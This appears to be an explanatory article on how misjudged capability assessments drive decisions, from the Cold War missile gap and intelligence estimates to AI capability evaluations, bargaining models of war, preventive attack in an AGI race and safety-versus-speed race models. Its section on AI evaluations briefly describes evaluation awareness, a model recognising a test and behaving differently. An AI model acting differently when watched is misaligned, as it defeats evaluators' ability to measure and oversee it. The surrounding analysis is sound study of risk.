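# How misjudged capability assessments drive AI deployment and escalation decisions

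## What a capability assessment is and how it enters a decision

A capability assessment is a judgement of what an adversary or a technical system can do. Governments assess other states' weapons and forces, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) assess their own models. The people who receive the assessment then decide what to build, attack, release or hold back, and a wrong assessment can change their decision.

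The "missile gap" is a well-known case. In February 1960, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missile launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, the same agencies estimated 10 to 25, and even that was somewhat high, according to the CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Meanwhile, US defence planners, who needed numbers, had used the projection, and both defenders and critics of the administration had drawn on it in a public argument about whether American missile programmes were large enough.

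### Capability, intention and forecast

A rival's capabilities are distinct from what it intends or will do. A state with a hundred launchers and no wish to fire them poses a different problem from a state with ten launchers and a plan to use them. AI testers similarly distinguish a model's capability from its propensity, which is how likely it is to behave in a certain way.

An estimate of current strength also differs from a forecast of future strength. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, estimates that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and that its leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. The current figure rested on what the agencies had learned about test ranges and deployment sites. The 1963 figure also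 depended on assumptions about undiscovered sites and building times, and the claim about what Soviet leaders wanted was an inference about their intentions.

A forecast of military strength often includes an unstated judgement about intentions. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the missile-gap estimates for the CIA in 1968, concluded that the agencies had expected a much faster deployment than Soviet leaders had probably authorised. The agencies had good evidence on how the missile performed but very little on how many the Soviet government planned to deploy, which it knew and worked to conceal. Theorists of conflict use the term "private information" for what one side knows about its own strength and the other cannot observe.

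An overestimate puts strength above what later evidence shows, and an underestimate puts it below. Making a worst-case assumption means acting as if a rival or system has a capability until somebody shows that it doesn't, whatever the best estimate is. The estimators of 1960 partly did this when they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. They were right, given how little of the country they could watch, but this reasoning left them with little that could have lowered their estimate.

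### How analysts and evaluators reach a judgement

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a question. The CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made*, which dates from John McCone's time as director in the early 1960s, describes the process. Officials who face a policy decision ask for an estimate. The CIA's Office of National Estimates drafts terms of reference, a set of questions about the country concerned, and each agency answers those in its own field from files, attachés, foreign broadcasts and returning travellers. The Office writes a draft from these answers. Agency representatives then review it word by word, which in hard cases takes twenty or more day-long sessions. Finally, the agency heads approve the estimate, and anyone who still disagrees records the dissent in a footnote.

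According to the CIA, analysts dissent over things that nobody can know, chiefly the future, and almost never over known facts. The ICBM forecasts fit that description. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 as 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. The Air Force's dissent of September 1961 fits less well. Its intelligence chief held that about 50 launchers had been in service by mid-1961, a question of fact that better intelligence collection could settle.

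Today the National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), runs the process in much the same order. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* adds that NIEs do not directly compare US and foreign strength, as a net assessment would. A reader who wants to know which side is ahead has to supply the assessment of US strength. Analysts must also follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which define, for example, "almost no chance" as 1 to 5%, "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%, and "likely" as 55 to 80%. They must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Confidence has been harder to standardise. Research from the National Intelligence University notes that the 2007 version of the standards did not define confidence levels, and that agencies have used the term inconsistently.

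The joint procedure is under strain. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *‘Little lily pads’*, published by The Straits Times, that the CIA had stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 and that none of them had focused on the war in Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and an ODNI official said output remained close to its historic level. A later version of the story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, cites one official as saying the CIA has recently resumed co-authoring some assessments.

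An AI capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, that a model's developer or an outside body runs to find out what the model can do. Evaluators can test the model directly, but it is hard to draw out its full performance and to know what the score means. Nine countries and the European Union set out a common method for automatically scored tests in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

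Evaluators first define the ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and choose tasks that represent it. They then try to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, training and computing budget, a process called elicitation. They test prompts and settings on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and keep the rest unseen for the reported score, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result. They grade the answers with a program or with a second language model, whose grades they check against human ones. They repeat the trials and report the score with its margin of error. The score can underestimate the model's ability if elicitation is weak, or if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark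 Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

A score leads to a decision only when someone compares it with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or limits release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly ties the meaning of risk thresholds in general to actions such as halting development or restricting deployment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open new ones.

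These thresholds are described in words. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. No benchmark score is equivalent to that description, so someone has to judge whether a model meets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a since-replaced Anthropic policy under which a capability report went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold, and informed the board before going ahead.

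### The decision rule

Such assessments inform decisions about targets, timing, deployment and escalation. A government uses them to choose which plant to bomb or which foreign programme to match, and when to act. The gravest choice of timing is preventive attack, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Timing also matters in technology races, where much depends on decisiveness, meaning how likely a small lead in performance is to win the race. Deployment has several stages, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal use and external release separately. Escalation is a step that intensifies or widens a conflict, intentionally or not.

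A simple rule from medicine and weather forecasting covers the common core of these choices. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *C* the cost of a needless response and *L* the loss from a missed threat. Holding back has an expected cost of *pL*. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, since the response is needless only if the threat is absent. Responding is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

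*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the same formula for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. If a missed threat is nineteen times as bad as a needless response, so that *L* = 19*C*, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%.

| Probability of the threat | Expected cost of holding back | Expected cost of responding | Cheaper choice |
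|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.38*C* | 0.98*C* | Hold back |
| 10% | 1.90*C* | 0.90*C* | Respond |
| 40% | 7.60*C* | 0.60*C* | Respond |
| 60% | 11.40*C* | 0.40*C* | Respond |

If analysts report 10% where the evidence supports 2%, their error of eight percentage points reverses the decision. Reporting 60% where the evidence supports 40% is a 20-point error, but it does not change the decision. The official vocabulary makes the smaller, more harmful error harder to notice. On the ODNI scale, the larger error changes the wording from "unlikely" to "likely", which any reader would notice. The smaller one changes it from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", and a busy official may take both phrases to mean no.

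The decision depends as much on the harm each mistake would do as on the probability of a threat. If a missed threat and a needless response would be equally harmful, the cut-off for responding rises to 50%, and mistaking a 40% probability for 60%, or the reverse, now changes the decision. Two governments that trust the same estimate equally can therefore act differently because they weigh these harms differently.

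A capability estimate supplies only part of *p*. If analysts give a rival a 50% chance of having a weapon and a 20% chance of using it if it has it, *p* is 10%. If they assume the worst and treat the weapon as certain, *p* doubles to 20%. But if the 50% estimate is sound and the true chance of use is 4%, *p* should be 2%, and the decision rests on a mistake about intention.

Often a third option is to gather more information, which Kohn includes as a test with its own cost. Suppose an inspection misses one real threat in ten and gives a false alarm one time in ten. At *p* = 10%, acting on its result has an expected cost of 0.28*C* plus the price of the inspection, compared with 0.90*C* for responding at once, so the inspection is worthwhile at any price below 0.62*C*. At *p* = 40%, it is not worthwhile even if it is free, because a clean result would still leave the probability at about 7%,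 above the cut-off. The National Academies describe a similar case in medicine, where an exercise test that moves the probability of disease to 0.98 or 0.76 is of little diagnostic use to a doctor who would treat at either figure.

The rule assumes that a response works and that both costs are known. It also ignores the rival's reaction to the response, which is a large omission in a conflict, and treats each decision as if it were the only one. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when false alarms make people less willing to comply with weather warnings, the best threshold for a warning can lie above the simple cost ratio.

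### Error, precaution and justification

When a government or developer responds to a threat that turns out not to exist, the assessment behind the response may have been wrong, but that single outcome cannot establish it. An event with a true probability of 10% fails to occur nine times in ten. In the example above, the assessment was wrong because the analysts wrote 10% on evidence that supported 2%, and this caused a response that nobody should have made. Reviewers can check the evidence the analysts had and, over many estimates, their calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

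From outside, a sound precaution can look like a response to a misjudged assessment, because the feared capability often turns out to be absent. If a decision-maker's cut-off for acting is a 5% probability, a well-founded estimate of 10% justifies acting, even though nine in ten such cases will turn up nothing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI gave no probability in either announcement. If a short pause does much less harm than the escape or misuse of such a model would, a small probability is enough to justify it, and later test results cannot make that decision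 unsound.

Some precautions are not based on a finding about capability. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step and not a response to a safety or security risk. If that is right, no later measurement of the models could show that a misjudged capability caused the delay.

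An estimate serves as justification when someone has already decided and uses it as the public reason. A lower *p* would not have changed the action. The analysts may still be honest, and their number may be right. ODNI's standards forbid analysts to shape a judgement to support a policy, but Reuters' sources, who did not name the topics, said that some analysts now take care not to contradict the White House. At a congressional hearing in March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, was asked whether Iran had posed an imminent threat before the US attack. She answered that the president determines what counts as imminent. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering* objects that it is the analysts' job to judge capability, intent and timing. The objection has force, because without an independent judgement there is nothing to check the decision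 against.

Dates are the first thing to check in the record. An order or budget that predates the estimate cannot have come from it, though an earlier draft or briefing might have reached the same people. Private figures also matter, because officials who read 2% in a classified paper and spoke in public as if it were 10% did not make an error of assessment. If a dissenter believed the low figure and still backed the action, that is evidence that the estimate was not decisive. An action that continues after the estimate is corrected is weaker evidence of this, since contracts and reputations can keep a programme going long after its original reason has gone.

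Precaution leaves different evidence, a document from the time in which decision-makers acknowledge that the threat is unlikely and explain why the loss would be too great to risk. This evidence is more convincing if they set their criteria before the assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends that developers decide what risk they will accept, and how they will choose between options such as deployment, before they begin the assessment. A developer who changes the threshold after seeing the score may have a good reason, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the score affected the release decision. One decision can also fall into more than one category, as when analysts overestimate a rival in good faith and a minister who had already made up his mind quotes them.

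## Escalation theory: how a wrong estimate of strength leads to conflict

The decision rule treats the rival as a fixed danger, but in a real dispute the rival also makes estimates and can offer terms. The political scientist James Fearon accounted for both facts in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the starting point for much later theory. He asked what prevents two sides from reaching a deal, since war destroys lives and money and both would do better to agree, without fighting, on whatever division of the spoils a war would produce.

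He gave two main answers: governments have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Private information leads to mistakes about who would win today, while commitment problems depend on forecasts of who would win later. He also considered prizes that nobody can divide, but thought this a weaker explanation because a government can usually offer compensation elsewhere.

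### Bargaining when both sides estimate

Suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each of them, whoever wins. A would win with probability 0.55, and both know it. War is worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to A, so A will accept any larger share. B expects 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 from war, so it will let A have up to 0.65. Any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 is better than war for both sides.

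Now let the estimates differ. A believes it would win with probability 0.7 and demands at least 0.6. B puts A's chance at 0.4 and concedes at most 0.5. No settlement exists. In general, if *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' estimates of A's chance, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are their costs, bargaining must fail when

*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

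Here the estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the total costs of 0.2. In the table, the estimates vary but A's true chance stays at 0.55.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | None |
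| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.80 |

The true probability does not appear in the condition. If both sides believe 0.8, both are badly wrong but they still settle, although B gives away more than it had to. If only A is too optimistic, by 0.15, a narrow range of settlements remains. Pessimism on both sides widens the range. A settlement becomes impossible when the two sides' combined optimism exceeds the total costs of war, so an archive that holds only one government's estimates cannot show whether a misjudgement caused a war. Higher costs also allow a settlement despite larger errors. If war cost each side 0.2, the same disagreement of 0.3 would leave room for a deal.

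Neither government can take the other's word about the evidence it holds, because each gets better terms if the other thinks it strong. Sometimes a state would also lose an advantage by revealing it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders expected to win comfortably, while Japanese planners privately put their own chances at about even if they attacked immediately. Japan could not explain its confidence to the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight.

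### Can rational rivals both be optimistic?

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that fully rational governments could not end up in the third row of the table. Their argument resembles a well-known result in economics, that two rational traders will not bet against each other merely because they have seen different evidence. If B is willing to fight, B must have seen something that favours B, so A should lower its estimate of 0.7. B should reason the same way about A. If both have the same prior beliefs and either can choose peace, they cannot both keep preferring war while knowing that the other does too.

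Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that the result depends on assuming that either side can secure a peaceful settlement on its own. In most crises, a state can avoid war only by accepting the other side's terms, which may be too demanding.

For example, suppose A gives B an ultimatum without knowing whether B is weak or strong. A would win a fight with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. A weak B would concede up to 0.8 and a strong B up to 0.5. If A demands 0.5, it is certain to get it. If it demands 0.8, a weak B gives in, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, where 0.1 is what A loses by fighting. A expects to get more from the higher demand if it thinks the probability that B is weak is above 0.4. A cannot rely on B's claim to be strong, because a weak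 B would make the same claim.

So war can break out even when A reads its evidence correctly. An error can also cause war. If the evidence supports a 35% chance that B is weak but A's analysts report 45%, A switches from the safe demand to the risky one, and the chance of war rises from zero to 65%. Slantchev and Tarar's reply seems to better fit a crisis in which one side issues demands. Fey and Ramsay's argument is stronger when the status quo continues unless both sides choose to fight. Fey and Ramsay's objection applies only to fully rational governments, and does not rule out that real governments become overconfident and fight for that reason.

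### Why overestimates and underestimates do different harm

Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), compared two accounts of how conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. One builds weapons to protect itself, the other sees this as preparation for an attack and builds its own, and the first concludes that it was right to worry. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and watches for weakness. Concessions encourage it, and only visible strength holds it back. The two models imply opposite policies, and a government has to choose between them without knowing for certain what its rival wants.

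Jervis's models differ over a rival's intentions, but they also show which errors about capability are dangerous. Overestimating a rival that wants only security leads a government to build weapons it does not need. The rival arms in response, which brings the overestimate closer to the truth. Later intelligence may then seem to confirm an estimate that was wrong when analysts made it. Underestimating an expansionist rival leaves a government too weak to deter or defeat it. A government can also underestimate a country it wants to attack and start a war it cannot win. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis noted that excessive military optimism often accompanies the outbreak of war.

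Overestimating a rival can therefore calm a crisis, because it makes a government willing to concede more, as in the last row of the table, but over several years it can also speed up an arms competition by leading the same government to arm. Whether an overestimate is the safe error depends on which of these situations the government is in.

### Windows of opportunity and preventive attack

Two governments can agree on every number and still fight if the balance of power between them is about to change. Suppose the province yields 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war now would decide who holds it in both years. A would win today with probability 0.7, so war is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. If A waits, B can offer it at most this year's entire yield of 1. Next year A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, so B needs to concede only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to avoid a war. Waiting is worth at most 1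 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A, which is less than war is worth, so A attacks.

B would promise A a share of 0.4 next year, which would make both better off than war. But once B is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise, and A knows this. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows more generally how a large, rapid shift in power can cause bargaining to fail even when neither side has private information.

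With these numbers, A attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.4 next year. If the chance would really be 0.5 but analysts forecast 0.3, A goes to war because it overestimates how fast its rival will grow, even though its estimates of present strength are accurate. American projections of Soviet missile numbers also overestimated the rival's growth.

Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) describes two kinds of window that can lead a state to launch a preventive attack. A window of opportunity is a chance to attack that is about to close, and a window of vulnerability is a period of weakness that is about to open. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, a state strikes because it believes that the enemy is about to strike. A window does not always lead to an attack. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) argues that leaders have often let favourable moments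 pass.

### The escalation ladder and unintended steps

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Thresholds divide the rungs into groups. One threshold marks the first open use of nuclear weapons, and another marks the start of attacks on each other's cities. Kahn thought that each side could threaten to climb to the next rung, and that a state which was stronger at that rung had an advantage before anyone climbed.

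The bargaining problem recurs at every rung. If each side believes it would do better one rung up, both may climb, and each step does more harm than the last. Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor. It implies that both sides see the same rungs and know which one they are on, but in a real war one side may regard an attack as limited while the other sees it as the start of a much larger attack.

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen examined how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might have damaged Soviet nuclear forces without any decision to attack them. NATO navies hunting submarines in northern waters could have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles. Air raids on radars and air defences could have blinded the system that warned Moscow of a nuclear strike. Soviet leaders would have seen their ability to retaliate shrinking and would have had little time to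 find out why. Posen attributed the risk partly to officers' preference for offensive operations and partly to the confusion of war. Soviet leaders might have estimated the damage quite accurately, but they would have misjudged NATO's purpose, and NATO would have misjudged how its own campaign was affecting Soviet security.

AI could make this problem worse by improving the search for nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes drones that follow mobile missile launchers and sensors that detect submarines passing through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A state that loses confidence in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second strike) may feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. It may also authorize local commanders to launch, or plan to launch on warning alone.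 These pressures can arise whenever the state believes the tracking works, whether or not it does. According to the article, new technologies often pass through a period of hype, in which people overestimate their effectiveness, and sometimes later through a "trust gap", in which people underestimate it.

The same article gives reasons to doubt the danger. Armed forces want systems that work and test them strictly, and leaders dislike handing over control of nuclear weapons. The article concludes that states confident in their second-strike capability have little reason to take risks with AI in nuclear systems, while insecure states have more. A confident state that overestimates a rival's ability to find its submarines could become insecure, and so have more reason to take those risks.

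Smaller wars can also escalate into great-power wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat this risk as the product of four terms: the rate of smaller conflicts, the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share that nobody manages to calm. In their reading, the Cold War powers avoided a direct war partly because their leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other. They expect AI to shorten the time leaders have to decide. They judge only the direction of these effects, not how much the risk would rise.

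### Preventive attack in the race for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. If the first country to build it gained a large and lasting advantage, its rivals would face an extreme form of the commitment problem. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines whether this could lead to war. It assumes that progress towards AGI will continue and considers the political consequences.

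Four variables make up the framework, as Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes it:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, whether as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

All four are estimates, and only part of the first concerns what an AI system can do. A leader could be right about a rival's models and wrong about whether bombing data centres would delay that rival by a month or by five years. The study puts the odds of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover to keep its lead. Slow diffusion of the technology would lower the risk, since a state that is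 behind can hope to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers that informing leaders about powerful AI might make an attack more likely. That follows if briefings convince leaders that AI would give a decisive advantage, but briefings could also correct an exaggerated belief in one.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and found that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. Many people would instead expect the state that has fallen behind to strike out of desperation. The difference may be because a state that already has AGI knows more about what it can do, and may be able to use it to make an attack easier and more effective. A state without AGI would have to attack a strong rival to avert a danger that might never arrive.

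The findings rest on reasoning about a situation that has never occurred, and "low" is a judgement without a number attached. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme of published opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about how large or how close the danger is might strengthen the pressure to act, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* supports the second possibility in the case of threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, because intelligence on the rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

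Patell and Guest break the fear that a rival might have of the United States into three beliefs: that AI can give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lasting ability to get its way on everything; that the United States is on course to obtain one; and that it would use this advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival gives the first belief a 30% chance of being true, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 40% if both are true. The rival would then put the probability of the threat at 6%. If its planners assume the worst and treat the first two beliefs as certain, the probability rises to 40%.

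The paper concludes that American reassurance need not be perfect, because it may only have to bring this figure below the level at which the rival would attack, but it identifies two obstacles. A country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act with vastly more power, and its leaders may change or develop new aims. Estimates can also attribute a capability to the wrong actor. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the private company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

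In a later article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which RAND summarises, Burdette and three colleagues described six ways AI might contribute to a war, including preventive war and bad advice from decision-support software. They again thought AI was unlikely to lead to a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression.

### Fearon on AGI and nuclear deterrence

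Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, the shift in power that would motivate a preventive attack is much smaller than many people assume. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

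His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion, and America's enormous advantage in wealth and weapons has not stopped its nuclear programme. Explosive economic growth from AGI would not change this. An analyst could therefore greatly misjudge a rival's AI-driven growth without misjudging its ability to conquer a nuclear-armed country.

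To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. If a plan had a thousand independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole plan would work only 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, because no real test data would exist.

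He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one. Misjudging how much a rival cares can therefore be at least as harmful as misjudging its conventional forces.

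Fearon also criticises worst-case reasoning about AGI. If planners assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, including at home, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligent system could not do, such as predict a general's coin flip or force thousands of people in factories and armies to reorganise overnight.

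Fearon argues that if AI makes it easier to break into military networks, commanders on both sides will be less sure that their systems will work when they need them. He suggests that this doubt could be "a mild force for peace", since it makes starting a complicated operation riskier. In bargaining terms, it makes both sides less optimistic about their own strength. The effect would disappear if only one side had the advantage and could find every intrusion into its own networks.

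Fearon presents much of his argument as informed guesswork. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from terrorists with biological weapons and from propaganda that destroys trust.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, complicates this reassuring view by noting that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. The uncertainty Fearon describes affects attacker and victim differently. An attacker needs to be almost sure that a disarming strike will work, while a government that fears one may act on a small probability. Nobody can calculate the chance of success, which should discourage the attacker but also prevents the frightened government from showing that the chance is negligible.

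Sarah Kreps, another contributor, therefore sees the main danger in a long period when no state knows how close its rivals are, and argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety, which creates other dangers. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, and a state that fears attack has reasons to be secretive. Mueller lists concealing AI facilities among the ways to make an attack less likely to succeed, and transparency among the ways to reassure a rival. A government that hides its data centres to protect them also makes it harder for its rival to know what they contain.

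## Formal models of technology races under uncertainty about the rival

Kreps argues for openness on the assumption that a race is safer when states know how close their rivals are. Game theorists modelling such races find that accurate information can also make them more dangerous. The bargaining model explains how misjudged strength leads to war, while the race models mostly concern accidents, in which a state rushes a new technology and causes a disaster that harms everyone.

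### Trading safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analyse two states competing to build a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. The race works as follows:

- Each state has a capability *x*, which stands for its research strength. It can be any number between 0 and μ, with equal probability.
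- Each state chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down one for one, so its performance is *x* − *s*.
- If A's performance exceeds B's by *d*, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where *m* is decisiveness.
- The winner uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster that harms both states equally.
- A successful winner gets 1, and the loser then gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. After a disaster both get 0.

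A performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness, *m*, is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Low decisiveness suits an early stage of research, when luck matters a great deal, and high decisiveness suits a race in which everyone knows what remains to be done. Enmity of 0.9 means that a rival's success is worth 0.1, little better than a disaster.

A's expected payoff is therefore

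*s*<sub>A</sub> × P(A wins) + (1 − η) × *s*<sub>B</sub> × P(B wins).

If A lowers its safety, it is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In a level race, cutting safety by 0.01 raises A's chance of winning by about *m*/4 percentage points, where *m* is decisiveness. That is 1.5 points when *m* = 6 and 5 points when *m* = 20. Because this gain grows with decisiveness, risk usually does too. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that it does in two of the three cases they consider. In the third, where capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when decisiveness is very high than when it is very low.

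### What the states know about each other

In the first of the three cases, states don't know even their own capabilities. In the second, each state knows only its own, and in the third, all capabilities are public. If the better performer always wins, the model becomes the earlier one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose formulas are short enough to work by hand.

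When capabilities are unknown, both states choose the same safety level, the lower of μ/(2η) and 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this uncertainty was close to that of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

When each state knows only its own capability, it chooses *x*/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1. A stronger state takes less risk because it will probably win anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, since governments guard such programmes closely. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out.

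When capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between the states, Δ. The leader chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/η).

For example, with η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is about 0.67. To catch up, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.07, so winning would be worth 0.07 to it. Losing is worth 0.1 × 0.67, which is also about 0.07, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety of almost 0.2, while losing would be worth only 0.08. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that gives the laggard no reason to overtake, and this level is lower when the gap is smaller.

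Whether publishing the capabilities helps therefore depends on what they turn out to be. The table shows results for μ = 2 and η = 0.9, assuming that the better performer always wins.

| Capabilities of the two states | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

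Two strong states act fairly safely while neither knows the other's strength. Once they learn they are nearly equal, both cut safety drastically. A moderately weak state with a much weaker rival takes risks while it fears it may be behind, and becomes careful when it learns it has a large lead.

Averaging over all possible pairs shows which effect is larger. These figures come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with η = 0.9.

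| μ | Capabilities unknown | Privately known | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4.00 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

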